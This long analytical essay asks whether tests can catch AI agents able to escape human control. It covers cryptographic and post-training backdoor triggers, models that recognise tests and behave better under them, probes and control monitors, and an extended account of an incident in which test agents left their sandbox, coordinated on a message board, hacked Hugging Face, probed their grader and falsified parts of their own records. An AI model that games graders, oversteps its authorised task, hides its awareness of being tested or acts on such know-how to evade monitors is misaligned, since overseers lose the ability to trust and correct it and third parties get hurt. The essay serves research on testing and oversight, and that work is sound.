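In the worst case, testers gain nothing by choosing each question based on earlier answers. In Srivastava's construction, the triggers are scattered so that every question has the same small chance of hitting one. But ordinary users would then hit them just as rarely on average. A model that is safe in tests and constantly unsafe in use needs a trigger that the outside world can supply and testers can't. For example, the model could behave unsafely only after receiving a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester without the key could find this trigger in a reasonable time. Because someone outside has to hold the key, this cryptographic design fits a saboteur who has planted a back door better than it fits an agent with plans of its own.

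Developers keep retraining their models after testing them. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that black-box tests, even with unlimited questions, cannot certify how a model will behave after one more training step. The proof relies on different internal settings giving the same outputs. If one layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix A and the next layer multiplies by the inverse of A, the two cancel out, so no question can reveal them, but they still change how the network responds to training. Bakman and colleagues can choose A so that training on a harmless example brings out a forbidden answer.

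Researchers have built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then failed them after a single update on harmless data. The researchers had to train the models specifically to do this, so the experiment shows that such models are possible, but not that they are common.

### Making tests more realistic

The obvious reply to premise 4 is to build better fakes. If the agent can't tell a test from real use, it can't save its good behaviour for the test. Santos-Grueiro has a formula that supports this reply:

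V ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the amount of information that the agent's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, and V is the largest possible difference between an action's probability in tests and its probability in real use. Suppose tests and real use are equally likely beforehand. If the agent could tell with certainty which it was in, I would be about 0.69 and the bound would be useless. If testers could reduce I to 0.005, the probability of any action could be at most 10 percentage points higher in real use than in tests.

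That is a real gain, but 10 points is a lot when the action is a takeover. Santos-Grueiro (2026) also notes in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that even weak clues may be enough when an agent can combine them over time. A long-term planner has plenty of time to do this.

The same paper also tries to reduce I by training the model so that its internal workings carry less information about whether it is in a test. In small, deliberately flawed language models, this reduced the bad behaviour without measurably harming their usefulness. But the results were uneven. Sometimes the bad behaviour faded even though a simple detector could still tell from the model's internals whether it was in a test, and sometimes more training pressure made the behaviour come back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such double behaviour harder but can't guarantee its absence.

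Testers can also copy real use directly. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that simulated deployment is better than traditional tests at showing how often a new model will misbehave in use. It reserves traditional stress tests for rare events. An opportunity to seize control would be so rare that a faithful copy of a million ordinary conversations might not contain one.

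Cohen's more basic objection is that tricking an advanced agent "might work until it doesn't", as he told the Center for AI Policy. The agent is assumed to be getting better at detecting fakes. Testers can feasibly build a convincing fake software task, but a fake chance to take over the world's infrastructure would have to pass whatever checks the agent could think of.

Tests that aren't perfectly realistic may still restrain an agent, because one that suspects it is still in a test may behave well in real use too. Igor Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, calls this suspicion an "acceptable byproduct" of realistic testing. In the earlier worked example, an agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it needed about a 0.80 chance of success before seizing control was worthwhile. If it thinks that one opportunity in four is a trap that ends in shutdown, its chance of success can't exceed 0.75, so it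 will obey. The tests would then deter the agent without revealing anything about its goals, and the deterrence would end once the agent learned to spot the traps.

### Extrapolating from weaker models

Developers could study a series of weaker agents and extrapolate the trend instead of testing the dangerous agent. Safe behaviour across many generations would be evidence about the next one.

Cohen rejects this sort of inference for agents that can recognise tests. He told the Center for AI Policy that even hundreds of papers and several years of results in which a test caught every unsafe agent would be irrelevant to agents that can tell they are being tested. In the Bayes example, this work would establish very precisely that q is 0.2 for agents that can't recognise the test, but the developer needs the value for an agent that can, which is 0.96.

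Cohen's argument is sound if agents switch suddenly from never noticing tests to always noticing them. So far, though, models have recognised some tests and missed others, and this has already affected the results of alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that researchers can therefore still study the problem directly in current models. Researchers can, for instance, compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. This weakens the claim that the whole field would be irrelevant, but the difficulty remains because the method depends on knowing when the model is suspicious, and a more capable agent might conceal that as well.

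When extrapolating capabilities, developers hope to see warning signs, such as partial success at hacking, well before an agent becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that the time between the warning sign and the danger may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that both may appear together because the same advance caused them. Even a test straight after training could come too late if the agent is misaligned and can act while its developer is using it internally.

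Mathematics can also show how far past behaviour predicts future behaviour, at least for an idealised agent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent understands its training environment correctly and always picks the action it expects to work best, then ask what an observer can infer about its choices in a new environment. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients whose blood pressure varies naturally, and its developer wants to use it on patients taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different beliefs about the disease fit everything the AI has seen and done but would lead it to choose opposite treatments for these patients, so nobody can tell from its record which one it will choose.

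Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can rule out some actions with certainty. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training. If the situation never came up in training, the condition can't be met, and the observer can't use the record to rule out any action. A real opportunity to escape human control presumably never came up in training.

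### Reading the model's internal workings

A developer can examine a model's internals as well as its outputs, which avoids some of the limits of black-box testing. For example, the hidden matrices in the models that Bakman and colleagues describe have no visible effect on the outputs but are present in the parameters. If researchers could find the part of a network that represents "this is a test", they could suppress it and run the test again.

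Srivastava works out how much a detector of this kind would help. The detector, or probe, reads the model's internal state and reports whether the model has switched into its unsafe mode. Its quality γ is the share of unsafe cases it flags plus the share of safe cases it clears, minus one. The number of samples that is sufficient to estimate the risk to within a margin r, with a probability of error no greater than η, is

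18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²).

A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case has a γ of 0.8. For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, about 62,000 samples are enough. If the probe is right 60% of the time, γ falls to 0.2 and the number of samples rises to about a million. The trigger's rarity in tests, which was the obstacle for a tester on the outside, no longer matters.

The calculation leaves two problems unsolved. First, some of the samples have to come from real use, which a developer doesn't have before release, so the method is better suited to monitoring than to approval. Second, the developer has to know how accurate the probe is, which requires examples where somebody already knows whether the model was in its unsafe mode. Those examples are missing for an agent that hides its intentions. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and check that the probe finds it, but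 a flaw that arose naturally may look different inside the model. Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has yet established that a particular internal feature corresponds to robust good behaviour rather than to good behaviour under test conditions.

Internal evidence still seems the most promising of the empirical replies, because it doesn't depend on fooling the agent. In the Bayes example, even a mediocre probe could provide more evidence than another hundred behavioural tests of the same kind, if its errors are unrelated to theirs.

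### Mathematical guarantees

A mathematical proof that a system is safe would make testing less important. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers build systems with three additional parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's co-authors include Bengio and Russell, who argued in *Science* that testing can't be relied on. Such a proof covers situations nobody has tried, and it holds whether or not the agent knows people are checking.

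Some theorists object that such proofs are impossible in general. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects such results, including the result that no procedure can decide, for every system able to run arbitrary programs, whether the system has a given non-trivial alignment property. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed verifier will fail to certify some safe behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough.

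These theorems are less damaging than they sound because, as Großmann acknowledges, they describe the worst case. A developer can choose an agent that is easy to verify and refuse to run any that isn't, so the verifier doesn't need to work for every possible agent. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* suggests a way round its own result, by attaching a separate proof to each decision and having the verifier check only that proof.

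The world model is the greater obstacle. A proof that a bridge is safe is only as good as the engineer's figures for the strength of steel. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly notes that proofs about robots hold only relative to the specification and the model, and that people make mistakes when they write specifications. Less ambitious checks can help a great deal, but they don't guarantee safety. In one result the review cites, the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out under the worst attacks fell from over 92% to less than 3%.

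*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that learns the rules of small puzzle games by playing them and writes the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The system can then prove that some positions are out of reach, even by sequences of moves it never tried, which no amount of testing could establish. The proofs apply to the real game only if the learned rules are right. So far the games have simple, separate moves and immediate feedback, and the method does not yet handle chance, delayed effects or much hidden information.

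A long-term planner in the economy would face all three, and it would also interact with people. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model for safety has to include human society, because an AI system's actions can have unforeseen effects both there and in the physical world. An agent could escape control by persuading somebody to help, and human behavior is the hardest part of the world to put into equations. Guarantees are therefore most plausible for agents whose surroundings people have deliberately kept small, such as the one in Cohen's sealed room, although even that room contains a human operator.

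## What has happened when such agents were tested?

The agents that developers tested in 2025 and 2026 were probably too weak to escape human control permanently, so the results can't establish whether Cohen's dilemma holds for the agents he has in mind. But these results show how far each half of the dilemma already applies. Models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. In July 2026, a test that OpenAI thought it had sealed off from the internet led to a break-in at another company.

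### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, correctly identified alignment tests this way and often understood exactly what they were for, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025).

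The results depend a good deal on how researchers test for awareness. The transcripts of "real use" have to come from some model, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of that model accounts for 11.25% of the variation in measured awareness, enough to change which models rank as most aware. It also found that a question chosen because it works well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so an aware model may score low because it was asked the wrong question. These effects make rates from different studies a poor basis for comparing models.

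Other testers count how often a model brings up the test unprompted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did this about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In those cases, it either challenged the tester or refused to answer. Anthropic said the model generally behaved "unusually well" after noticing a test.

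Anthropic then checked whether the model behaved well because it noticed it was being tested. Its researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and these had grown stronger during training. The patterns were active when the model read invented emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

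This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's awareness of being tested and its behaviour changed. But it only partly matches the dilemma. Even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic found no sign of intent to deceive. The company suspects that noticing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even if that is right, the test scores overstate how well the model behaves outside tests.

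Counting remarks also misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In April 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview that included evidence from the model's internal activity. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that this activity showed awareness of a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, including some where the model wrote nothing about it. The 13% and 29% figures come from different tests and methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether test awareness has increased. But the second figure does show that a developer who reads only the model's words will underestimate how often it recognises a test.

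An outside organisation declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model's outputs so often stated that it was in a test, according to an Anthropic document cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The paper also found that every model it examined had some internal distinction between tests and real use. It predicts that this awareness will persist because it appears to increase with model size.

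OpenAI's findings from November 2026 suggest the same conclusion. Its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, and performed about the same on most alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. He reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone can't establish that, because two equally well-behaved models would produce the same results if one simply commented more on its surroundings.

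Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models notice. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra more than 13,000 tasks to test whether it could control its written reasoning when asked. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. A model with that much control could still notice tests but stop mentioning them. OpenAI is exploring monitoring methods that don't rely on written reasoning alone.

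*The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself. The essay also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a multinational review led by Yoshua Bengio, which concluded that the gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify as safe is widening.

### Two tests that disagree about the same model

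After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same question differently. It put models in a simulated network, with no access to real systems, and recorded whether they attacked outsiders by planting malicious code in software that other people use.

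| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | No figure | 48% | 0% |
| UK AISI | Completing a simulated attack on outsiders | 0% (smaller set of runs) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents its result as evidence that Astra is the company's most aligned model, but Astra did several times worse than its predecessor on AISI's test.

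Astra may have done well on OpenAI's test because it recognised that it was being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the situation was contrived and probably easy to recognise as a test, and that Astra did recognise it in at least the 50% of runs where it reasoned about how it would be graded. That figure is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's definition of such reasoning, or metagaming, covers more than noticing a test. But if Astra had noticed the test in only half the runs and behaved like Sol in the others, it would have gone out of bounds about 24% of the time. Its score of zero therefore leaves two explanations: Astra really did behave better than Sol in this situation, or it recognised the test almost every time and often didn't say so.

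A model that suspects it is in a simulation might attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt, in which case AISI's result is weaker evidence about real use than it seems. Unclear instructions also contributed to the attacks, which fell substantially when AISI told Astra that anything not on the list was off limits. However, AISI also found that Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning and went past them anyway.

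On balance, this episode favours testing. Astra is among the models most aware of tests, yet a harmless simulation still exposed a serious fault in it. That couldn't happen if current models recognised every simulation and behaved well in all of them. The episode also shows that one good score is weak evidence of reliability. OpenAI conceded much of this six days after release, when it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

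### Forty-four incidents before the summer

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR left out tests researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. Its own capability tests produced 18 of the cases, selected from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from safety reports Anthropic published about its Claude models, including 13 about Mythos Preview. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR believes most of the publicly reported cases happened during real use.

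METR graded the 44 cases on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and on deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. Some cases came close to the overreach an agent would need to set up a small rogue deployment, in which copies of it run without permission. The agents appeared far from able to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

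The collection can't show how common such behaviour is. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise depended on what companies chose to publish, so Anthropic's large share may only mean that it discloses more. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. The 44 cases do show that agents overstep and deceive even when no one has designed a test to provoke it, and that until the spring of 2026 this behaviour was visible in their records.

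### How a routine test became an attack

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity capability. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and a specific weakness to turn into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability.

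Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible, though its creators didn't intend this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The main model in the test was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to collaborate with other agents and to be persistent, which made it less likely to give up on impossible tasks.

There had been warnings since May, when agents stuck on training tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach started leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of that store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed its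 cyber tests on July 7. The people in charge of incident response didn't yet realise that agents had been communicating with one another.

Most of what is known about what happened next comes from two accounts that appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

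OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of July 8, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the new package store. Other agents found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the message board and put more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 95% of the agents were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

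The agents also organised themselves. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to the agent that took over. Agents developed rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, a way to sign their messages. The coordination often failed, and some of the group's shared theories were wrong. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, however long it ran.

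On July 10, an agent found and posted to the board login credentials for Hugging Face that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the agents obtained files from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Agents dropped other projects to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

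Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents. Early on July 12 a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, shut down at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced a security breach on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its own research infrastructure, and the next day it connected the two events. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

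CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reported in September that incidents similar to OpenAI's had occurred at Anthropic. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

### Were the agents after the answers or the grader?

OpenAI says that the agents tried to cheat on the test by finding solutions online, and that they targeted Hugging Face because it might store the answers. It considers the case an extreme example of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer didn't intend.

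Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated grader worked, hoping to deceive it. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't use these flags because they had concluded from the ExploitGym research paper that the grader would examine the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

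OpenAI had not set up any grader of the kind the agents treated as a threat, and they could have received full marks by submitting the flags on the first night.

The evidence for this motive is good but imperfect. The investigators used an AI system to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined at the busiest time. According to its labels, 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The primary motive was the grader for about 60% and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate because a past attempt may also show how the grader treated it. OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete rather than simply wrong.

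A developer can keep answers out of reach of agents that seek them. But agents that try to find out how their score is determined have a reason to probe anything connected with grading, including the developer's own systems.

This is also the closest real case so far to Cohen's thought experiment about the box and the camera. The agents formed theories about what determined their score and ran experiments to test them. Some arranged for information about the grading process to reach the board after their own runs ended. Cohen's first assumption, that capable agents form hypotheses about where their reward comes from, looks much less speculative than it did in 2022.

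Other behaviour doesn't fit his account well. A number of agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results might help the group, which an agent that cares only about its own reward shouldn't do. Many of them thought they no longer had a chance of a good score, so they had little to lose, and recruiters pressured reluctant agents. But agents also shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and the investigators saw no free-riding.

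Alex Turner's view, that reward strengthens habits, explains this part better. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that it had been rewarded for this sort of conduct. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure increased during one training run, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. An agent with strong habits of persisting, probing and collaborating might have acted much as these agents did even if its score was not a final goal.

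### What the incident means for the dilemma

The agents knew they were being tested, and all their effort went into how the test would be scored. According to the fifth premise of the dilemma, an unsafe agent that recognises a test behaves well so that its developer will release it. These agents behaved badly because they were the impatient kind, which tests can expose. They wanted to pass the task in front of them, and release had no bearing on that.

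Investigators did not find evidence of longer-term aims. Some agents ran for days, and one that was running low on its computing budget handed its notes to a successor, but everything they pursued related to the same evaluation. The agents put a lot of work into misleading the automated grader, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small trials in which an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions. None of the 44 earlier incidents had gone that far. But the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, which an agent with a long-term plan would have to do, and they wrote down what they were doing in reasoning that investigators could later read.

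That is reassuring about these agents but less so about testing. OpenAI was running a capability test in a sandbox that it believed was closed, and the agents opened the sandbox. The dilemma was not supposed to apply to capability tests, because the danger was supposed to come from deliberately giving an agent a real opportunity to escape. For agents with strong hacking skills, a test can therefore be dangerous even if the testers only want to know what the agent can do.

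The agents did not act as a check on one another either. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. But such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. One carried on, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". In the whole set of transcripts, the investigators' search found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none did so. This somewhat supports Cohen's doubt that AI guards would protect people from other AI systems, although nobody had assigned these agents to guard anything.

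OpenAI says its products have protections that the test left out. In a new evaluation, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These experiments are preliminary, and the company whose safeguards failed ran them against an attack it already knew about. If the results hold up, ordinary customers face much less risk than the July events suggest. But a developer has to remove some protections to find out what a model can do, so the protections don't solve the problem for the people who run the tests.

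Defenders of testing mainly stress that people found out what the model had done. An alert led OpenAI to the cause, the transcripts survived, and the company shut down the model before it went any further. The internal model was never meant for release, so the test didn't keep a dangerous product off the market, but it did show what that style of training can produce. This defence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI learned what its test had shown only after the harm was done, and the first public sign of trouble came from the victim. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal piece, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

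### How much the investigators could see

Three people did the independent investigation in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was more than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

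OpenAI gave the team the agents' unedited reasoning, made nine researchers available and twice invited the team back to study more data. The transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and the team couldn't question the main model, which the company had locked away. The team's remit also excluded the break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the training that led to the behaviour and the quality of the company's safeguards.

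The team also had no mandate to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the question most important to Cohen's argument. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators would need deep access to the developer's systems to answer it, so that they could trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address its causes. METR expects that to take weeks or months.

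## Which capabilities belong on a list of dangerous ones?

Tests may show whether an agent could escape human control even if they can't show whether it would. Cohen relies on this difference when he proposes how to identify dangerous long-term planning agents. He told the Center for AI Policy that the best way is to list capabilities that indicate an agent could escape control and take over infrastructure, and then to estimate the resources and training needed to build such an agent. An ability that is harmless in itself can belong on the list if it makes escape more feasible.

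*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which Kolt and Bengio also worked on, suggested a rule for using a list like this a year before the *Science* proposal. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it has bad goals. The rule lets people act without first proving what the model's goals are, but it also catches agents that would have behaved well. Cohen accepts this, and he isn't optimistic that anyone can precisely separate the dangerous agents from the rest.

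### Lists from 2023 and 2024

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Most of them are ways to attack or influence people. Situational awareness covers a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training, testing or real use. It is on the list because it would help a misaligned system evade oversight.

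President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave a much shorter list. Its definition, quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), covers models that perform at a high level on tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

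In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Russell, agreed on five "red lines" at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously. It also shouldn't be able to mislead its designers or regulators about how able or likely it is to cross the other lines. The line on power covers a system's actions rather than its abilities, so a capability test can't check it.

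### The lists in use in 2026

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Code and a Californian law, defines tiers of capability for most of them. At the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works by itself for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out an escape.

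OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was still applying these thresholds in September 2026. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards are "research categories", which have no such thresholds.

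Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, research that AI has automated, and misaligned systems that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research. It adds a lower-level threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out" that they would significantly undermine human control.

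The newest list is in a US bill from September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, lists the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and unauthorised cyberattacks. According to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of the last two from AI systems. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, instead reports that the bill would prohibit any system with such capabilities. The first arrangement would let a developer keep a useful model, but nobody knows how to remove an ability reliably.

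| Capability | Shevlane and colleagues | US order, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | OpenAI's own | Anthropic | Google | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deception, evading oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
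| Manipulating people | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Long-horizon planning | Yes | No | No | Part | Part | Part | No | Part |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | No | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

*"Part" means that the list covers the capability only within a broader item or as a subject for research.*

All but one of the lists include the ability to make weapons, although this ability has little bearing on whether an agent could escape. Knowing how to make a pathogen wouldn't get an agent out of a data centre, though it might be useful in a later takeover. Planning and self-replication matter far more for escape, yet none of the three companies has a separate threshold for either.

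OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, testers can measure the capability, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. When it revised its framework in 2025, it judged that it did not yet understand the routes from autonomy and self-replication to harm well enough to track those capabilities closely. These criteria are a sensible way for a company to decide what to test, but they favour abilities that are easy to measure over those that matter most for keeping control of AI systems.

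### How testers measure them, and where the best models stand

Cyberattack is the capability with the best evidence. To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model must find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested GPT-6 Astra against this threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

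Human experts then had Astra attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a single file, Astra's attack broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. The result bears on Cohen's question because an agent escaping from its developer would first have to break out of a sandbox.

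Each company measures automated AI research differently, so a company could be well past one rival's threshold and far from another's. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI capabilities progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and progress looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, AI normally improves ninefold in a year, counting gains in both computing power and algorithms, so doubling the rate would mean about an 81-fold improvement. OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met by a superhuman research agent, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. With Anthropic's ninefold baseline, a full year at five times the normal rate would mean an improvement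 of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. Google's lower threshold requires only that AI has accelerated progress "substantially".

The speed-up is hard to measure, because progress can also accelerate when a company hires more people or buys more chips. Google may use its own records of how fast it is progressing as well as formal tests, reasoning that no outsider is likely to work harder than Google at using its models for this research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the version of the threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. That finding may no longer apply to the company's best models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item citing the Financial Times,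 reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so they were far from replacing a research team.

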